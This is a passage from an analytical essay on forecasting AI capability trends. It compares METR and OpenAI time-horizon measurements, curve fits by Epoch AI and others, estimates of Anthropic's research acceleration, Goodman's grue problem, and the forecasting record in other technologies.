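| 80% success, no impossible tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% success, one fifth impossible | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 3.9 months |
| 80% success, one fifth impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

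If none of the tasks were impossible, the calculation gives the same 16 minutes that Faisal reports. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon on the others would be almost three times as long and would have grown much faster. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of impossible tasks. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending a curve from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of less than one hour. The 50% horizons are much closer to the data, and METR's, at 27 hours, is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

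The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates human effort. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the same job will appear shorter in its data than in METR's. In a small experiment from METR's original time-horizon study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to resolve the same issues. A difference of that size could account for most or all of a 12-fold gap.

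OpenAI and METR also define success differently. OpenAI counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without human intervention, so an agent that needs one clarifying answer may count as a failure even if it saves hours of work. METR's instructions are meant to be complete from the start, so its agents should not need to ask.

Naam's ratios therefore don't measure how much METR overstates ability at real work, but there is still good evidence that models do worse on real work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its own models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

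### Tasks that require judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

However, the models had improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design counts as useful only if it passes a threshold, so models can improve steadily below that threshold without producing any useful designs.

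METR found similar weaknesses in an earlier test. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

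These findings rest on little data. Faisal notes that METR has few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in its new task set are estimates. Experts can also disagree about what makes an evaluation useful, so a different group of researchers might have accepted some of the designs.

### Level and slope

A model can do worse on real work than on tests and still improve equally fast on both. The difference at one date is a difference in level, while a difference in the rate of improvement is a difference in slope. If in-house horizons always stayed at 1/33 of test horizons, both would have the same doubling time, and real work would lag behind the tests by

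log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, the lag would be about 18 months. A difference in growth rate has a larger effect over time. If test horizons double every 3.6 months and in-house horizons every 5 months, the ratio between them nearly doubles each year.

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are differences in level, as is the lack of useful evaluation designs. They affect what a score means for an employer today, but only repeated measurements can show that the trend is wrong. Naam also claims that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark charts predicted, which would be a difference in slope. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. The calculation from OpenAI's success rates also gives slow growth at 80%, but much faster growth at 50% or if many of the tasks were impossible. The evidence for a difference in slope is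 therefore much weaker than for a difference in level.

Other measurements point to rapid improvement outside METR's software tasks. The Remote Labor Index score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, though it cannot exceed 100%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine benchmarks in areas including science, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons differed greatly in length across the benchmarks but generally grew about as fast as in software, where METR had found a doubling time of seven months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

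That comparison covers models only up to 2025 and relied on existing benchmarks, so it can't show whether messier work kept up with the faster growth since. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on tasks with less checkable results may not have sped up in the same way. METR's ratings for evaluation design rose over a year from "clearly below" to "borderline above", but that change has no unit, so it can't be compared with a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

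## Fitting curves to past progress

To find out how fast AI is improving and whether progress has sped up, researchers fit a curve to the scores of successive models. Their answer can depend on which models they include, what they put on each axis, which curves they try, and how they choose between them.

Most analyses use only frontier models, those that beat every earlier model when they came out. In the April 2026 study that found no acceleration on WeirdML, Epoch AI also tried three alternatives: the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

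The vertical axis determines what a straight line means. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it means a gain of the same number of points every year, while on METR's logarithmic graph it means a constant doubling time. The same progress can therefore look straight on one graph and curved on the other. Because of the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a steady gain in ability could look like fast growth in time horizons followed by slow growth.

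The horizontal axis is usually the release date, so the slope combines growth in computation with better ways of using it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used pretraining computation instead, which means that extra pretraining computation can't explain why newer models kept scoring above the fitted curve on hard mathematics.

### Exponentials and S-curves

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first but levels off at a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic function, e^t / (1 + e^t), which has a ceiling of 1. It is steepest at t = 0, its inflection point.

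| t | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^t | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Logistic | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Logistic is lower by | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

If time horizons double every 131 days at first, one unit of t is about 189 days. The S-curve is then 5% below the exponential 19 months before its inflection point, and 27% below it six months before. METR's intervals for the best models are much wider than that, so one measurement couldn't reveal even the 27% gap. Fitting a slightly slower exponential would also make the gap smaller. Early data therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists or how high it is.

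After the inflection point the two curves separate quickly. A logistic curve never exceeds twice its value at that point, so a claim that the inflection has already happened is easy to test.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's study used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
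- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice versions of the AIME
- a similar index built from the WeirdML V2 programming tasks

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
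| Two straight lines | separate a and b for reasoning models and for others |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with new values after the break if the data justify it |
| Slightly accelerating line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually pass closer to the data it was fitted to, even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the first few models, measured how far the predictions missed the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this. The main criterion was the root mean square error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether a different curve came out best when it left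 out one model or a tenth of the days.

Suppose a forecaster in October 2025 uses Epoch AI's more recent index data to fit one line to all the record-setting models since GPT-4 and another to the reasoning models only, then predicts the next four records.

| Model | Actual score | One line for all models | Line for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 151.7 | 153.1 |
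| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 152.4 | 153.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 154.3 | 155.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | 155.3 | 156.8 |
| Root mean square error | | 2.4 | 1.1 |

In the full study, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted those three best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

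The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The method has two other limits. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The eight candidates also don't include an S-curve. Those with a break or two lines could have shown a slowdown, but none levels off smoothly.

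### Growth rates on the Epoch index

Epoch AI updated its estimates with data up to 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, and another to 10 other record-setting models, which rises 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, and Epoch AI extended it to predict the next record. For 10 September, it predicted a score of 165.6, with a 90% interval from 162.2 to 171.2. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

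Epoch AI's data includes 20 other models released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August, and none set a record. The best score stayed at 162.5 while the trend line rose to 164.5. That two-point gap is only about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, though someone who fitted a curve in August might have seen a plateau.

The slower line, at 6 points a year, is less reliable because it averages a slow period and a fast one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.2 to 130.0, or 3 points a year. It then rose to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain (its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1), but these figures suggest that progress in non-reasoning models also sped up in late 2024, so the new training method may not explain all of the acceleration.

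### The S-curve hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted a single logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

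They also proposed a model with two S-curves, which they multiplied together:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is set to zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and boosts what that model can do. Their fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

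A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If k technologies each follow a logistic curve, and all are still far from their inflection points, the product grows like e^(kt). Each time one levels off, the coefficient of t falls by about one. On this view, reasoning sustained growth as base models levelled off, and only another breakthrough of similar size could keep it going.

The paper compares the curves by their average squared error. The last column is its square root.

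| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | 54 |

This comparison unfairly favours the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose that curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 to the total, while overestimating a 30-second horizon tenfold adds only about 20. Every curve was also judged on the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call plateauing a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and say the question should be decided with new data.

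Later data have ruled out the single S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used then. If the curve passes within a few minutes of that value, the horizon at its inflection point was below about 140 minutes, and its ceiling is under five hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 55% longer on METR's January 2026 tasks, so a comparable ceiling on those tasks would be roughly seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released on the date printed on the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

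The model with two S-curves is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 would give about five hours by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level by the end of February 2026, so both forecasts were too low even before they were due to diverge. METR's November results show no plateau, but they came only five months after the predicted inflection in reasoning. If data refute an S-curve with a stated date, anyone can refit the model with a later inflection and a higher ceiling, so the data can't refute the general claim that growth will eventually level off.

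### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, to look for a more recent acceleration at one company. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. To measure acceleration, an analyst fits a line with one bend and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

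With the bend at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on confidential evidence, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team was not unanimous.

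The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to its research, provided that AI plausibly caused the speed-up (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. Using that period as the baseline makes the later rate look more impressive, and the period may not include the fastest earlier rate, which the policy uses for comparison.

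The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running series of forum posts, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, rather than a new benefit from using AI in its research.

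The public index partly supports this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. For OpenAI, between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, the ratio is only 1.1 if the break falls at GPT-5, in August 2025, but 1.65 if it falls at GPT-5 Pro, which came two months later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Anthropic's late acceleration is clear, but there are too few data points to tell whether OpenAI sped up at the same time.

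### A jump or a faster trend

A single large improvement can also make a fitted line steeper. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new, more capable line of models. It scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1 point above the trend. The measured speedup also depended on where Anthropic placed the bend in the line. The slope after the bend was 1.86 times the slope before it with the bend at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6.

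Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the speed of progress. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and the newer models' scores kept rising faster than the old trend. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

These models make a jump alone unlikely, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope:

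score = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀)

The last two terms apply only after time t₀. J is the size of the jump and c is the lasting increase in speed. For example, if scores rose 15 points a year before the break and 29 points in the year after it, the 29 points could all be steady progress, or they could be a jump of 4 and about 25 points of steady progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69.

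If the jump does not recur, progress over the next year continues at 25 points a year rather than 29. dprkay's fit shows that the public graph can't determine how much of the acceleration will last. It doesn't show that a jump happened, because dprkay fitted it by eye, left out the smaller Sonnet models and used an extra adjustable parameter.

### What outsiders cannot check

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Outsiders can't check either conclusion properly. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of evidence that METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take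 part in the assessment, notes that the reasons for crediting AI were redacted.

The redactions also hide rival explanations. One Anthropic researcher's favoured interpretation of the acceleration appears in the report, as dprkay quotes it, as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers can't judge whether METR was right to give this factor less weight. They also can't rerun the tests on the unreleased models, and neither could METR, which worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and did not request access to those models.

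Anthropic plausibly argues that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. An independent evaluator's judgement based on the full data is also better evidence than a company's own statement. But the public evidence supports only a ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, and is little help in identifying the cause.

### Other sources of apparent acceleration

More frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year. If the company releases its newest model once a year, the public frontier is on average 6 points behind. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The public score gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch, even though research has not sped up. Frequent releases also give more models a chance to set a record through a lucky score. Epoch AI reduced the first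 effect by interpolating between records, and its conclusions stayed the same.

*Unreleased models.* If a company shortens the delay between finishing and releasing a model from six months to three over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in 12, a false speed-up of 25%. Including unreleased models can correct this, but analysts have to date all models the same way. If they date older models by public release and newer ones by internal use three months earlier, a year of progress appears to take nine months. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Brinsa says this puts them on the same timeline as the released models.

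Changing the tasks in a benchmark can change the measured growth rate, even for models already tested. After METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Part of the increase came from the change of tasks, which alone raised measured growth since 2023 from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Testers can measure this effect by running the same models on both sets of tasks, but outsiders would need the internal benchmarks to do this for AECI. Most of those benchmarks were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the newest scores, which determine the slope after the bend, depend on the few that were still hard.

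## Whether a trend can be projected without knowing its cause

A fitted curve describes only past models. Forecasters often extend it to future ones, although nobody has an agreed explanation of why models have improved. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The measure has followed a regular curve over many models.
2. Whatever produced the curve will keep working, or something with a similar effect will replace it.
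3. The measure will keep its meaning over the range of the forecast.
4. The curve will therefore probably continue for some time.

The curve may be less regular than it looks, because people share graphs whose points fall near a line and ignore benchmarks whose scores jump around. Even on METR's graph, the estimated doubling time ranges from 89 to 196 days, depending on the period. A trend this rough can support a forecast of a few months, but not one of several years. After 90 days, the time horizon would have doubled at the faster rate and grown by 37% at the slower one, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.5. After two years, they differ by a factor of 22.

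The causes of past progress may also run out. Forecasters reply that a new cause often takes over when an old one weakens, and AI has at least one good example. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who extended the capability curve would have predicted this better than someone who knew that pretraining had stalled and expected capability to stall too. But one example is weak evidence that a new cause will take over in time when the next one weakens.

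What a measure means can change as its value rises. Cotra points out that people can rarely split up a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but they can usually divide a month-long project and work on the parts in parallel. If every long project could be divided into shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply without any further gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully happen, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Forecasters could switch to another measure, such as the calendar time a large team would need, but they would have to collect a new series of measurements before they could project a trend.

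### Goodman's problem

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past regularity alone isn't enough to determine what we should expect. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, which would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

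Rules of this kind are easy to write for AI. METR's longest time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, and the three rules below match exactly up to that date.

| Rule | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 272 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months until November 2026, then every 7 months | 89 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months until November 2026, then stays the same | 27 hours |

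Goodman argued that we can't choose between the rules by simplicity, because which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary. In English, the simpler rule is the one that mentions no date. But suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if someone examines the object before the date, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". AI forecasters have a similar difficulty choosing a scale. Over a short, noisy record, a straight line may fit both a measure and its logarithm, and the two lines lead to different forecasts.

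Goodman argued that people should prefer terms they have often used in successful predictions, such as "green", over terms with no such record, such as "grue". This rule doesn't determine whether to project AI capability along an exponential curve or an S-curve, because both have long records in forecasts of technology.

In practice, forecasters use what they know about the subject to choose between curves. Several of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared did about equally well over six months, although they imply very different long-run futures. The best one has separate lines for reasoning models and other models. To someone who had never heard of reasoning models, that split would look as arbitrary as the date in "grue".

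Goodman's problem therefore shows that projecting a curve requires some background knowledge, but it doesn't show that forecasters need a theory of scaling. Knowing that a developer can't get more chips may be enough to expect a slowdown. Knowing how often trends in other technologies have continued also helps.

### Forecasts in other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws on the costs of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar power. Two of the laws matter most here:

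- Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total amount manufacturers have produced so far, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted for each technology. This version of Moore's law extends Gordon Moore's prediction about transistors to any cost that falls exponentially, and time is its only input. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, comes closer to a causal explanation, because people often take it to mean that manufacturers learn by doing.

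The researchers fitted each law to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was nearly as good because production usually grew exponentially. If production is x = Ae^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law, in which cost is proportional to e^(−mt), makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. As long as production grows at a steady rate, ignoring it makes forecasts almost no less accurate. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs and Moore's law would not, but the data contained too few such cases to show which is right.

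Adding more causes to a model did not always improve its forecasts. A law that combined time and production fitted past data well but predicted later costs so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law produced a large error, Wright's law usually produced one of similar size in the same direction, so knowing how much manufacturers had produced seldom prevented the largest errors.

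Forecast errors could be large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the main forecasting laws.

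Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at how uncertainty grows with the length of a forecast. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a forecaster should start from the latest value and not from a line through all the past values. Suppose the shocks are independent with standard deviation s, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past changes. The variance of the error τ years ahead is then

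s²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. They are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. The first reasoning models appeared about 26 months before November 2026. If AI progress follows a random walk with drift from month to month, and the record starts with those models, a forecast for 26 months ahead has a typical error about 2.7 times as large as one for six months ahead.

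Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies and found that it described the actual forecast errors well. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. They conclude that historical data can capture long-term trends "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories." Experts who knew those stories did not always do better, and for several decades they underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three.

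This record probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, but a product that fails after three years has too little data to qualify. Some technologies also don't get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond show that the price of a solar module fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years and nuclear power became two or three times as expensive.

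AI also differs from these technologies in ways that make forecasting harder. The database included only technologies whose unit of measurement stayed the same, whereas AI tests saturate and testers replace them. AI measures also change much faster. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, so a tenfold drop in price takes about 22 years. METR's time horizon now changes by that factor in one year, so even a one-year forecast spans a tenfold change, during which the trend could break.

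### Forecasts of AI progress

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

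Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The table compares this with the two forecasts and with extrapolations of METR's published trends.

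| Forecast or projection | Horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months from 1 hour in February 2025 | 8 hours | November 2026 |
| Doubling every 131 days from 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 | 37 hours | November 2026 |
| Doubling every 89 days from the same value | 92 hours | November 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | end of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | end of 2026 |
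| METR's measurement | 27 hours | November 2026 |

The January forecast has held up well, and the March one looks too fast. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 35 hours by the end of December. The projections that used the longest and shortest doubling times missed by a factor of more than three, in opposite directions.

The rate of growth behind the March guess was reasonable. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, close to the rate METR later found. The error more likely came from the starting value, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the starting value is too high by some factor, every later forecast is too high by the same factor. The tasks had also changed by November. If METR's new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, the horizon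 on the old tasks would have been longer than 27 hours, and the March guess would look more accurate.

One successful forecast is weak evidence of skill, especially when the interval was meant to contain the result only 60% of the time. Epoch AI's forecast of the next record on its index was also accurate, but it extended only about three months past the previous record. Forecasts of a plateau have done badly so far. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's data, and models passed its ceiling within months.

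### Limits on the inputs

Anyone who knows why a curve has been rising can look for limits on the cause, which a plot of scores against dates doesn't show. Money is an obvious limit. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it would reach $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion after seven. Developers would have to slow the growth in spending long before then, and most further growth in computation would have to come from cheaper chips. Chips and good training text can also run short.

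A new driver of progress can also produce a burst that can't last. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning and increases that share tenfold a year. After two years, reinforcement learning uses all of the computation and can grow only as fast as the total. Someone who projected a curve fitted to those two years would wrongly assume that growth from shifting computation to reinforcement learning could continue.

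A combined curve can hide such changes. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and then Anthropic each got a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the industry's curve joins parts of the two companies' curves, because each company led the field after its own acceleration. In that case, the industry's curve will keep its slope only until the gain runs out at every company.

The newest candidate driver is AI itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models add to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed persuaded Davidson that a shortage of computation for experiments is not yet a tight limit. It could still become one as more AI models do research on the same chips.

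A shortage of computation might also slow the discovery of better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, developers would no longer get the extra benefit such methods bring at larger scales. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their methods every few months and training runs grow too little in that time for scale to account for much of the gain.

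### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Events in 2026 show the risk of relying too much on known causes. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on the same set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The standard scaling law gives no reason to expect the loss to fall by the same amount every year. If computation grows by the same factor every year, a power law lowers the loss by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller as the loss falls. It shrinks faster still if the loss has an unavoidable minimum.

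The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 gives a rough idea of how large the change was, although they measured it on web text, not code. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.878 takes 1.6 times as much computation. Lowering it to 0.744, a year's progress at the new rate, takes 45 times as much. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the change. Better training text or better methods probably contributed, unless the measurements are misleading.

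gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, suggests that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but argues that other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, the new rate will not last.

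The measurements are open to some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it would not explain why loss fell so fast in 2026, long after the switch. The set of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is.

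Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of explanation. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and one of its models has already reached about 0.76. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, the next models would reach that range in five or six months. If OpenAI was catching up, the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide, and reaching that range would take one and a half to two years.

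Neither approach to forecasting would have predicted the acceleration. Extending the earlier trend in loss would have given a slope that was wrong by a factor of seven, and applying the scaling law to steady growth in computation would have predicted a slowdown. Yet Epoch AI's capability index stayed close to its earlier trend until at least September 2026. So a capability trend can be steadier than the factors that drive it, perhaps because developers put more effort into one method when another stops producing gains.

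However, the loss data cannot replace measures of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and the open-weight models that Ivanov studied kept improving at a fixed loss.

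### Projecting from inputs

Forecasters can also project what goes into a model instead of projecting its scores directly. They estimate how fast computation and efficiency will grow, then use past data to convert this growth into capability. This requires a stable relation between inputs and results, but not an explanation of it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2024, starts from a scaling law of the form

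L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the unavoidable loss and the other letters are fitted constants. It then estimates how much more efficiently newer models use their parameters and text, as if N and D were larger than they really are. Earlier work on image recognition had found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months.

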